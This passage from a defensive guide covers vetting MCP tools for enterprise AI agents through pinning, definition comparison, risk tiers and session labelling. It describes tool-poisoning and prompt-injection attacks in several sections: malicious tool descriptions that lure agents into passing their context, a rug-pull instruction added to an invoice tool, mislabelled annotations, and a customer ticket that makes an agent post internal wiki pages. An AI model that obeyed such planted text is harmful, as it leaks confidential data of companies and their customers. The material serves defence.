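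Each action looks legitimate on its own because the company has approved the server and the analyst is allowed to read the invoices. Unlike in the WhatsApp demonstration, the data leaves in a call to the malicious tool itself, so someone inspecting the call could notice the extra invoices.

Microsoft writes that such techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It does not say how many attacks occurred or name any affected organisation, so its account is weak evidence of how common the techniques are. The defences it recommends rely heavily on its own security products.

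Microsoft's main advice is to treat a tool description like a system prompt, the standing instructions an agent's developer writes. A company should therefore review a supplier's changes to tool descriptions as carefully as it would review changes to the system prompt. Microsoft also recommends scanning descriptions for imperative language, which would probably catch the Invariant Labs examples but not a malicious description that avoids giving orders.

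### ContextLeak, August 2026

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of that subtler kind in *ContextLeak*. A malicious tool can send out only what the agent puts in its arguments, so the attacker needs the agent to choose the tool and then pass its own context to it. The researchers trained a small language model to write tool names and descriptions that achieve both. The descriptions typically present the tool as a recommended starting point and imply that it works properly only with complete information.

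They trained the writing model by trial and error on 800 simulated users, each with a request, an invented conversation history and three to five harmless tools. A description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool. Otherwise it scored 1 plus a value of up to 1 for how fully the arguments reproduced the target text. For requests and conversations, half of that value came from the length of the copy and half from its similarity:

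similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one text into the other) ÷ (length of the longer text)

A ten-word request copied with one wrong word has a similarity of 0.9. The researchers then tested the finished descriptions on 200 new simulated users. The table shows how often agents chose the malicious tool when it targeted each kind of data:

| Model running the agent | User's request | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
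|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

When an agent chose the tool, it usually handed over most of the target text. On Qwen-3-8B, the average similarity was 0.99 for requests and 0.85 for conversations. The attack also worked on models the attacker had not trained against, which matters because an attacker rarely knows which model a company uses.

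In a more realistic test, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20 tools to choose from and picked the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. The lower rate may be due to the model, the larger number of tools or both. Jia and colleagues also found that attacks aimed at the tool list became less effective as the number of harmless tools grew.

Four detectors, including one built specifically for MCP, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. Two models trained to resist prompt injection chose the malicious tool in 10% of cases or fewer. However, the model they were based on picked the correct tool only 18% of the time even without an attack, so this is weak evidence of how such training would affect a capable agent.

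ContextLeak did not extract emails that an agent had just fetched, because the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then stopped. An employee's request and earlier conversation can still be confidential, especially if they include summaries of emails. The tools in ContextLeak were malicious from the start, but a developer could add the same kind of text to an approved tool in an update. A human reviewer may do better than the detectors by asking why a tool needs the information it requests. A tool that sorts email, for example, shouldn't need the whole conversation.

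### How often approved connectors change

Descriptions often change for ordinary reasons. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked both directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
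| Connectors that began supplying general instructions to the model | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the web addresses they use | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to create, edit or delete | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |

Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32. The new tools let an agent create channels, invite people, and edit or delete messages. The connector's scopes rose from 1 to 34. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. Google Drive's gained 12 tools, including ones that share, overwrite and delete files. Of the 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools, 16 were in ChatGPT's directory and 5 in Claude's.

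PromptArmor does not identify any of these changes as malicious, and most look like normal product development. Postmark's genuine server grew from 4 tools to 24 in about a year, adding functions such as explaining why an email didn't arrive. Its developers labelled the tools that delete or change data, published numbered releases and added automated tests. Similarly, the 283 connectors that began supplying general instructions were using a field that ChatGPT had just introduced.

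A new tool can change a company's risk even if it was added without malicious intent. If the company approved Google Drive when the agent couldn't share files, the new sharing tool creates another way for data to leak. Postmark's new tools include one that creates webhooks, which automatically send notices about email to a chosen web address. Postmark lets companies restrict those addresses to their own domains, but a company has to know that the tool exists to do this.

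Some changes are hard to classify. The connector for a service called Aleph gained an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool returns wrong or incomplete results. The feedback could help developers fix faults, but PromptArmor warns that it may contain the data the user was working with.

PromptArmor sells monitoring of these changes, and its headline makes them sound more frequent than most customers would find them. One change every nine minutes comes to about 6,700 in six weeks, or an average of fewer than three per connector. The changes PromptArmor itemises add up to only about 3,900, and it doesn't explain the difference. A few vendors account for many of the changes. Datadog alone had 310, while 63% of connectors had none.

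The 37% may nevertheless be too low for connectors listed throughout the study. PromptArmor counted 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 were listed for only part of the six weeks and had less time to change.

Studies of other MCP servers also found frequent changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial sample and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. About 41% had changed without a new identifier, for example through a rewritten description, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Such a move could mean that someone has hijacked the server or that the company running it has changed its cloud supplier.

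### What pinning, comparison and fresh approval can catch

Pinning means running one fixed version of a server until someone approves another. Comparing definitions means storing each tool's name, description and inputs and checking them again later. Each method catches changes that the other misses:

| Change | Does pinning stop it? | Does comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration's new description | No, the same code returns both descriptions | Yes |
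| postmark-mcp's hidden recipient | Yes, if the company had pinned an earlier version | No, the definition did not change |
| Invoice server's new instruction | Not if the vendor runs the server | Yes |
| Slack's 18 additional tools | Not if the vendor runs the server | Yes |
| A ContextLeak tool at first installation | No | No, there is nothing to compare it with |

Pinning works for local servers, where the company controls the installed program. It should also cover the packages the program depends on, because an attacker may alter one of those instead. Postmark's genuine server depends on three packages, each pinned to an exact version. But pinning also prevents the company from receiving security fixes automatically, so someone has to review and install them.

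For comparison, software usually computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the definition changes. The reviewer then looks at the difference. In Microsoft's invoice case, it might look like this, with the hostile text left out:

```diff
  "name": "check_invoice",
- "description": "Check a supplier's bank details",
+ "description": "Check a supplier's bank details [new instruction]",
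  "properties": {
    "supplier": { "type": "string" },
+   "invoice_summary": { "type": "string" }
  }
```

The new input is as revealing as the new description, because checking bank details does not obviously require a summary of other invoices. The comparison should also include annotations and any general instructions the server provides.

The check has to run on the definitions the employee's own host receives, because a malicious server can send a harmless version to everyone else. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents a tool that does this from between the host and the server. The tool treats the definitions from the first connection as the reference, so they need a proper review.

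Fresh approval means a changed tool stays off until someone accepts the change. Whether a host can enforce this depends on the product and its settings. At PromptArmor's average rates, a company with 20 connectors would need to review about 13 new tools and 9 rewritten descriptions every six weeks. That is manageable, although popular connectors such as Slack change more than average. Reviewers can focus mostly on new write tools, inputs and scopes, and on descriptions that mention another server's tools.

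PromptArmor suggests estimating a connector's future risk from its past changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that past changes are a poor guide to which servers to recheck. Over 89 days of registry data, re-auditing the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Most servers had no past changes to rank them by, and about half of the description changes were on newly arrived servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description's hash changes, and checking the whole catalogue periodically. The study covers each server's short registry description, not the tool descriptions that reach the model, but the argument for checking every change applies to both.

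None of these checks reveals a change in how a vendor's own server handles data if the tool definitions stay the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, includes servers whose developers add a backdoor while keeping the tool interface the same. A legitimate vendor might also start sending queries to another AI model or keep logs for longer without changing the definitions.

Testing a tool's behaviour can reveal some of these changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days and found that seven tools' answers changed although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Such changes can be harmless, since a tool that reports current conditions should give new answers. In a simulated rug pull, a check based on this approach cut corrupted calls from 93 to 20.

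A server that returns the right answer but secretly keeps a copy would still pass such a test. If it sends the copy through the company's own mail account, as postmark-mcp did, the extra recipient appears in the mail logs. If a vendor's remote server stores or forwards the copy from its own machines, the company has no log of this and will probably find out only if the vendor or an outside researcher discloses it.

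## Ranking individual tools by risk before enabling them

Before a company enables a tool, it can find out what the tool reads, whom it can reach and whether its effects are reversible, even though it cannot see everything that happens on the vendor's servers. The answers can differ between tools in the same connector. Slack's connector, for example, can both search messages and delete them. According to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, both Claude and ChatGPT let administrators control individual tools, so a company doesn't have to accept or reject a connector as a whole.

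### Six questions about each tool

A policy can require approvers to ask the same six questions about every tool. They can test most of the answers with a spare account instead of relying on the vendor's description.

| Question | What raises the risk | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the data it reads? | Payroll, legal advice, passwords, unfixed security flaws | Run the tool under a typical user's account and see what comes back |
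| Can outsiders write what it reads? | Mail from strangers, portal tickets, shared channels | Send a harmless message from an outside account and search for it |
| Who can receive what it sends? | Addresses the model can choose, guests, customers | Use the tool, then look from an outside account |
| Can someone undo its effect? | Sent mail, permanent deletion | Try to undo it in a test account |
| Whose permissions does it use? | A senior employee's token, or a service account with wide access | Compare the OAuth scopes with what the account can open |
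| Who runs the server? | An unknown developer, or a vendor with many subprocessors | Check the package's source, the operator and the contract |

The account a tool uses affects several of the other answers because it determines how much data the tool can return. The operator matters even if the tool cannot send anything, because an outside operator receives whatever the tool reads.

A tool that shows information to outsiders counts as irreversible even if the service has a delete button, because deleting a record does not undo the disclosure. An employee can delete a comment that a customer has already read, but the customer still knows what it said and may have a copy by email.

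PromptArmor's audit covers sensitive data, outsiders' text and outbound actions for common connectors. These are some of its entries:

| System | Sensitive data | Text from outsiders | What the connector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Contracts, credentials, legal correspondence | Messages and attachments from any sender | Send, schedule, forward, draft, label, archive, delete |
| Calendar | Attendees, agendas, attached documents | Titles and descriptions in invitations | Create, change and cancel events, and answer invitations |
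| Slack | Private messages, incident channels | Channels shared with other companies, messages from third-party apps | Post, schedule, create channels, edit or delete earlier messages |
| Jira | Security tickets, roadmaps, customer escalations | Portal tickets, outside collaborators' comments | Create and edit issues, comment, change status |
| Customer database | Contact details, contract terms | Web forms, and emails that the system turns into cases | Create and update records, run queries |

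Anyone who fills in a "contact us" form on the company's website may be adding a record to the customer database that the agent later reads. This is easy to overlook because only staff can log in to the database.

The audit describes whole connectors, so an approver still has to consider each tool separately. The Gmail entry covers searching, drafting, sending and deleting, but a company might want only the first two. PromptArmor also warns that some "read" tools do more than read. A mail connector may download an attachment to the local machine for the model to process, and a malicious file could then exploit the program that opens it. An approver can check for such downloads by having the agent read a message with a harmless attachment and then looking for new files on the computer.

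### What MCP's own labels say about risk

MCP has a small vocabulary for describing some of these properties. The specification introduced tool annotations in March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each can be true or false:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | It may delete or overwrite data as well as add to it | True |
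| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

A host that follows the protocol's defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may delete data and contact outsiders. According to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post on annotations, many servers have no labels and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

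Even accurate labels can mislead. A developer could honestly label a tool for sending mail like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

A tool that sends messages is not destructive in MCP's sense, because it adds a message and deletes nothing. But nobody can take the message back. A host that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would let the tool send it without confirmation.

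The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on the setting, because "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside the employee's computer. A developer might regard Jira as a closed system and set the label to false, even though customers can read comments through the support portal.

Some hosts already act on the labels. Dumbris reports in *MCP Tool Annotations* that the Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor asks for confirmation before running any tool not labelled read-only. Claude Code uses the same label to decide which tools can run at the same time, and ChatGPT's developer mode marks tools as "READ" or "WRITE". Dumbris develops a proxy that uses annotations to control access, and so favours their wider adoption. However, a malicious server could avoid VS Code's confirmation window by labelling a tool that deletes files as read-only.

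That is why hosts must treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, tells hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on such labels. When the project first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a label that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the original proposal at Anthropic, thought hosts should ignore these labels. In the end, the specification called all labels hints and let each host decide how much weight to give them.

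Ignoring every label is stricter than necessary. If an unknown server labels a tool destructive, the host can act on that label with little risk, because the worst result is an unnecessary confirmation window. Only labels that make a tool look safer need to come from a trusted source. However, according to Model Context Protocol, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted. An administrator who enables a server may therefore also cause the host to rely on its labels.

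Labels are more useful when the company knows who wrote them and can check them. GitHub's MCP server has a mode that offers only the tools GitHub has labelled read-only, and about 17% of users turn it on. A company that writes its own servers can similarly rely on its own labels. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or a sandbox instead of a label when a company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

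### Proposed labels for sensitive data and outbound transfer

The current labels don't cover two of the most important facts about a tool. None of them indicates that it reads sensitive data, and `openWorldHint` combines receiving text from outsiders with sending data to them. Dumbris describes three additions from a community discussion in March 2026:

- `sensitiveHint` would mark a tool that accesses or returns credentials, personal data or financial records.
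- `egressHint` would mark a tool that can send data out, for example by email, upload or publication.
- `reversibleHint` would separate moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently.

These labels would let a host distinguish a mail search, which is sensitive but sends nothing out, from a tool that sends mail. Currently, a developer could honestly label both a mail search and a web search as read-only and open-world.

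A web search would still be hard to label, because its search terms can leak data but Dumbris's examples of outbound transfer are all deliberate acts of sending or publishing. A developer could label it as sending nothing out unless the definition of `egressHint` includes search terms and web addresses.

GitHub and OpenAI made a more detailed proposal, SEP-1913, after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. It would also label the results a tool returns, so that one email could be marked as more sensitive than another. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811 on GitHub, contains trial code for the proposal. Servers could use it to label credentials and health, personal and financial data, along with where data comes from, where it goes and how serious the outcome could be.

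None of these labels was part of the standard by late November 2026. In March, the Model Context Protocol project counted five proposals for new annotations or closely related features, two of them formal drafts and three at an earlier stage. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, set up a group to review them, but the group can only make recommendations. The list of changes in the July specification contains no new annotations. In November, the charter still listed whether further labels were worth standardising as an open question.

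Dumbris expects a future version to add labels for sensitivity and outbound transfer. Until then, a company can keep its own labels in its list of approved tools. If it writes its own servers, it can also put the labels in a metadata field that MCP reserves for custom information. A ready-made host will ignore a field it doesn't recognise, so custom labels work only with software the company has configured to read them.

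### What published methods rank

Security teams often want a recognised method to support their decisions. Four published works are useful here, but none of them ranks individual tools.

| Work | What it covers | How it sets priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 57 threats to MCP systems | A score out of 50 for each threat |
| *MCP-38* | 38 threats | No severity scores; groups threats by the kind of remedy |
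| OWASP | Ten categories of risk | A numbered list without scores |
| NSA | Design and operation of MCP systems | Separates tools by the sensitivity of their data |

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two older Microsoft methods. STRIDE sorts threats into six kinds: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. DREAD then scores each threat from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and adds the five scores. A total of 40 or more is critical, and 25 to 39 is high.

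Prompt injection gets 10 on every scale and so has the maximum of 50. Tool poisoning gets 46.5. Data exfiltration, the main concern for a company connecting its mail, scores much lower:

5 (damage) + 7.5 (reproducibility) + 2.5 (exploitability) + 10 (affected users) + 0 (discoverability) = 25

A score half a point lower would have made it a medium threat. The damage scale gives information disclosure 5 points and the destruction of data or loss of a system 10. This might suit a power station, but for a law firm a leak of client correspondence may be worse than a day without email. The zero for discoverability means that attackers would find the threat hard to discover, which EchoLeak and other published attacks make doubtful. Scoring it as a publicly known threat, worth 8 points, would raise the total to 33.

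Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective, and some of their scores are hard to reconcile. They list data exfiltration twice, giving it 5 for damage the first time and 10 the second, under "data leakage and compliance violations". Intercepting or altering data in transit scores 30 as a threat to the host's connection and 39.5 as a threat to the server's. A leak of one customer's data to another scores only 15, partly because they rate it as nearly impossible to reproduce and as affecting one user. However, Asana's bug in 2025 may have exposed data from about 1,000 customers.

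*MCP-38* avoids this problem by not scoring severity. It includes only threats that someone has carried out, in a laboratory or in practice, and groups them by the kind of remedy they need. A company can use it as a checklist. Its entry on excessive permissions, for example, describes a tool for summarising email that can also send and delete messages. Sorting threats still involves judgement. *MCP-38* classes prompt injection as information disclosure, while Huang and colleagues class it as tampering.

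*MCP-38* also compares five MCP security tools against its list of 38 threats. Together the tools cover at most 18. None covers injections hidden in the data an agent retrieves, or approval fatigue, in which users stop reading the requests they approve. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence about a server, but not enough to approve a tool.

The *MCP Top 10* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, was still in beta in late November 2026. It lists exposed tokens and passwords first and prompt injection sixth, but OWASP gives no scores, so the numbers are better treated as labels than as ranks. Huang and colleagues' scores, by contrast, put prompt injection first. An approver can draw questions from several of the OWASP entries, such as whether a tool's permissions have grown over time and whether anyone logs its calls.

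The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the most direct advice on grouping tools. It recommends "data classification zones", which separate tools for public data, such as weather reports, from tools that handle health, financial or other sensitive records. This avoids a numerical score, but someone still has to classify the data. A mailbox is difficult to classify because it contains everything from newsletters to legal advice. The cautious choice is to classify it by its most sensitive contents, but this puts searching mail and sending mail in the same zone although they carry very different risks. Zones therefore work well for the question about sensitivity but don't address the other five questions.

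The NSA also advises companies to prefer a local MCP server for private data, though a local server can still be malicious, as postmark-mcp was. The NSA recommends reviewing MCP server code as strictly as the company's process allows and restricting what each tool can access.

### Why adding up scores misleads

A company could try to improve on these methods by scoring tools instead of threats. The following example is illustrative. It rates each tool from 0 to 3 on four of the six questions:

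| Rating | Sensitivity of data read | Untrusted input | Outbound reach | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or public | None | Nobody new | Nothing changes |
| 1 | Routine internal data | A few known partners | Colleagues | The employee can undo it |
| 2 | Confidential | Customers or guests | Outsiders already in the ticket or channel | An administrator can undo it, or there is a time limit |
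| 3 | Serious harm if leaked | Anyone | Any address the model chooses | Nobody can undo it |

Searching mail scores 3 for both sensitivity and untrusted input. It sends data to nobody new, assuming the company has approved the host, the server and the model provider, and it changes nothing. Sending external mail has the opposite scores because the tool reads nothing itself but can send to any address, and nobody can recall the message.

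Searching mail: 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6

Sending external mail: 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 6

The tools for sending email and searching messages both score 6 points in total, but they need different controls. An employee who approves each outgoing email can check the recipient and the text. Approving each search would help much less, because the employee can't tell from the search terms whether the results will include a stranger's message. A rule based on the total has to treat both tools the same way. Requiring approval for scores of 6 or more would interrupt every search, while raising the threshold to 7 would let emails go out unchecked.

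Such ties are common. Four ratings from 0 to 3 can combine in 4^4 = 256 ways, and 44 of those combinations add up to 6, more than for any other total. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell which ratings produced it.

Giving more weight to some ratings breaks one tie but creates another. If outbound reach and irreversibility count double, sending mail rises to 12 and searching stays at 6, but a tool that permanently deletes mail, with ratings of 0, 0, 0 and 3, also scores 6. Using the highest rating instead of the sum doesn't work either, because all three tools then score 3.

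Adding the ratings also lets a low rating on one scale offset a high rating on another, even though a permanent deletion is just as permanent when the tool reads nothing confidential. DREAD has the same weakness, so a zero for discoverability could offset most of the 10 points that data exfiltration got for affected users.

### Tiers set by rules

A company can avoid these trade-offs by sorting tools with rules. In this illustrative version, the approver starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

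1. If the company hasn't approved the server's operator, or the approver can't answer one of the six questions, the tool stays **off**.
2. If the tool deletes data permanently, or creates access that lasts after the conversation ends, it stays **off** unless a named manager grants an exception.
3. If someone outside the company and its approved suppliers can receive what the tool sends, an employee **approves each call**.
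4. If the tool reads confidential data or outsiders' text, changes existing records or reaches colleagues, its use is **restricted** to certain staff and to the mailboxes, channels or projects they need.
5. If none of these applies, the tool is **open** to everyone who has the agent.

Keeping a tool off when an answer is missing follows the same principle as MCP's defaults and gives vendors a reason to answer questions about their subprocessors. The second rule covers forwarding rules and public sharing links.

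The table places six common tools in these tiers and rates each for sensitivity, untrusted input, outbound reach and irreversibility, in that order.

| Tool | Ratings | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | Restricted |
| Create a draft | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Open |
| Post in an internal channel | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | Restricted |
| Comment on a customer's ticket | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 5 | Approve each call |
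| Send external mail | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 6 | Approve each call |
| Delete mail permanently | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | Off |

Permanent deletion has half the total score of a mail search but falls in the strictest tier. A deletion tool that moves mail to a bin, from which the employee can restore it, would be classed as restricted instead, because it changes existing records without destroying them.

A drafting tool can be enabled only if it cannot also send. PromptArmor's audit lists creating, updating and sending drafts together, so an approver should check whether one tool does all three. A draft can still do harm if the employee sends it without reading it, but they at least have a chance to notice an unfamiliar address.

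Posting in an internal channel moves up a risk tier if the channel has guests from another company, who can read the posts, or if the chat service previews links. The company can keep the tool in the restricted tier by using only channels without guests and switching off link previews.

Help-desk software often lets staff choose between an internal note and a reply to the customer. If one tool does both, and the model chooses between them through an argument, the approver should classify the tool by the risk of sending a reply. A draft proposal for MCP called Tool Resolution could allow each call to be classified separately. The host would send the server the arguments for a planned call, and the server would return labels for that call. If the host trusted those labels, it could post internal notes without asking for approval and ask only about replies.

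The third rule also covers search terms and web addresses, so every web search would need approval. Many companies would find this impractical and might allow web searches without approval when the agent has no access to confidential data. Whether that is safe depends on the agent's other tools. Model Context Protocol similarly describes a tool called `search_emails` as neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

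These rules still need judgement, especially about which data is confidential, but they turn many disagreements into questions someone can test. For example, if two reviewers disagree about whether a customer can read a ticket comment, one of them can log in with a test customer account and look, whereas no such check would settle whether the comment deserves a 2 or a 3. None of the four published works tests whether its method prevents leaks, and these tiers are also untested, so a company should compare its classifications with the incidents and near misses it records.

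### What to record and when to review a tool again

An approval is easier to check later if it includes the evidence behind it. An illustrative record for the ticket comment might look like this:

```yaml
tool: add_comment
server: help-desk connector, run by the vendor
definition: full copy and hash saved 1 December 2026
host: product and version tested; shows the whole comment before posting
permissions: the support engineer's own; read and write tickets
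data read: none
recipients: customer and anyone copied on the ticket
recipient test: comment visible from a test customer account
undo: not possible; the service emails each reply
logs: tool, arguments and user, kept by the host
tier: approve each call
approver: head of support
expires: 1 March 2027
```

The record names the host because the same tool can be riskier in one host than in another. Huang and colleagues tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven hosts, using the same model in all but one. All four attacks succeeded fully in Cursor, and none succeeded fully in Claude Desktop. They also found approval windows that left some of a tool's arguments out of view to the side, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. If a company relies on employees to approve outgoing messages, it needs to check what the window displays when a message is long.

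The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every deployed agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known security problems, and logging each call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. Many MCP products record very little, so an approver should make a test call and find it in the log before enabling the tool.

The expiry date follows *MCP-38*, which suggests, as an example, that permissions last at most 90 days. Reviewing every tool that often could take a lot of time, and a hurried reviewer may renew each approval without checking the tool. A company could keep the 90-day limit for tools that can reach outsiders and allow a year for the open tier.

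Some changes should trigger a new review before the approval expires:

| Change | How the company can find out |
|---|---|
| A tool's description, inputs or annotations | Compare them with the saved copy |
| A new tool or OAuth scope in an approved connector | The host's administration page, or a fresh consent request |
| A different operator, web address or subprocessor | Vendor notices, and checks of the server's address |
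| Wider access for the account the tool uses | The company's regular access reviews |
| New readers or writers, such as guests in a channel | Reports from the chat or tracker administrator |
| A different host or model | The company's own change process |
| A newly published flaw or an incident | Security advisories and the vendor's status page |

Connectors change often enough that a company needs software to do the first comparison. Under the July specification, a host can also ask a server to notify it when the server's list of tools changes. This helps with a cooperative vendor, but a malicious server can withhold the notice.

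The setting for new tools matters as much as the original review. In ChatGPT's custom mode, an administrator can enable all new actions automatically, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions until someone reviews them. Enabling only new read actions could still let in a new web search tool. Disabling new actions is safer and causes little inconvenience if someone reviews them regularly.

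A tool can also become riskier without any change to its code. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that a company later reuses to handle sensitive information about the people or assets at a location. The original approval would have assumed public data, so the record should state what the tool is for, and a new use should count as a change even if the code stays the same.

Changes in who can read or write are the hardest to catch. When a project manager adds a supplier to a Slack channel, the supplier can read what the agent posts there, but the tool's definition and scopes stay the same. The manager may not know that an agent posts in the channel, and whoever approved the tool may not know that the supplier has joined. The company's Slack administrator can address this by keeping a list of the channels the agent uses and requiring a check before anyone adds a guest to one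 of them.

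## Why tools must also be assessed in combination

A company can check every tool carefully and still approve two that leak data together. In PromptArmor's example, a company lets its agent read pages in Confluence, Atlassian's software for internal wikis, and read and answer customers' tickets in Zendesk, a help-desk service. Each connector looks reasonable on its own, since reading the wiki sends nothing to outsiders and a help desk exists to answer customers.

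A customer then files a ticket that contains a prompt injection, and the agent fetches an internal Confluence page and posts its contents as a reply to the customer. The example is hypothetical, but it follows the same steps as the Atlassian ticket demonstration, spread across two vendors' products. Confluence gave a page to an authorised user and Zendesk delivered an authorised user's reply, so neither vendor would find a fault in its own product. Willison points out that vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the way data leaves their own software, which they can't do for combinations that customers assemble.

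Requiring an employee to approve each reply helps, but the employee may not recognise that a paragraph of the reply came from an internal page. The organisation may also have approved the reply tool before it gave the agent access to the wiki.

### Labelling everything in a session

A company can turn the lethal trifecta into a routine check on a session, meaning one conversation with its own context:

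1. List every tool and built-in function available in the session.
2. Label each one yes or no for private data, untrusted content and external communication. If nobody knows the answer, the label is yes.
3. Combine the labels. The session has a property if anything in it does.
4. Flag the session if it has all three.

The list has to include tools the employee doesn't intend to use, because a prompt injection can make the model call any tool it has. For PromptArmor's example, the result is:

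| Available in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confluence, reading pages only staff can edit | Yes | No | No |
| Zendesk, reading and answering one customer's ticket | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The labels depend on how the company sets up and uses each tool. If the agent can search other customers' tickets, Zendesk also provides private data and so has all three properties on its own. If staff paste customers' emails into wiki pages, Confluence also provides untrusted content.

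Built-in functions are easy to forget because they don't appear in the list of connectors:

| Built-in function | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and browsing | No | Yes | Yes |
| File upload | If the file is confidential | If an outsider wrote any of it | No |
| Memory | If earlier sessions used confidential data | If earlier sessions read outsiders' text | No |
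| Answers that load outside images | No | No | Yes |

Web search provides two of the trifecta's three properties, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If it is on, adding a read-only Confluence connector supplies the third, access to private data, even though the company has never enabled a tool meant for sending data. Switching off web search in sessions that read the wiki may be the simplest remedy.

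A tool that runs code on the user's computer can be even more dangerous because, unless it is restricted, it can read local files and contact any website. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers combined such a tool with an MCP calendar server and a malicious calendar invitation, which only had to supply the instructions.

Memory makes it harder to say where a session ends. If the agent saves a note about salaries on Monday, that note may still be in its context when it searches the web on Tuesday. An injected instruction can persist in the same way, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to test for this. Starting a new conversation therefore clears the labels only if memory is off.

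A flag shows that a leak is possible but doesn't indicate how serious it would be. A wiki of canteen menus and a wiki of board papers get the same label unless the company treats the menus as public. A company can compare flagged sessions by their "maximum completed effect", OpenAI's term for the most consequential thing an agent can do before an independent person or system has to approve the next step.

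### Why labels scale better than reviewing every set

Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a security review has to consider every possible combination of tools, because an agent may use any of them together. With five connectors, each either in or out, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. Leaving out the empty one gives 31. The number roughly doubles with each new connector, while the number of labels rises by three:

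| Connectors | Labels to assign | Non-empty sets to review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,048,575 |

With labels, reviewers don't have to assess each set separately. Adding a tool can give a session a new property but can't remove one, so if all five connectors together lack one of the three properties, every smaller set lacks it too, and one check clears all 31 sets. If the five together have all three properties, reviewers can use the labels to see which connectors to keep apart.

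Suppose a company labels its five connectors like this:

| Connector | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confluence, staff pages | Yes | No | No |
| Jira, internal project | Yes | No | No |
| Mail search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zendesk, one customer's ticket | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slack, posting in a channel with guests | No | No | Yes |

No single connector has all three properties, but 18 of the 31 possible sets of connectors do. Each of the 18 contains at least one of four pairs: Zendesk with Confluence, Zendesk with Jira, Zendesk with mail search, or mail search with Slack. The company can avoid all 18 by offering three separate agents: one with Zendesk and Slack; one with Confluence, Jira and mail search; and one with Confluence, Jira and Slack. It must also turn off or label the built-in functions, since web search would give the second and third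 agents all three properties.

### What tests of combined tools found

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for much the same three properties in 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, three reviewers checked its work, and the researchers then ran the candidate tools in Cursor. They confirmed at least one property in 1,062 tools, and all but 19 had only one. Only two servers provided all three. Most leaks from this collection would therefore need tools from more than one server, so reviewing each server alone would miss them.

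The count of two is probably too low for office software. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers found hard to get. Of 54 communication and email servers, Zhao and colleagues classified nine as having access to private data but only three as taking in text from outsiders, although messages in a mailbox are often both private and written by outsiders.

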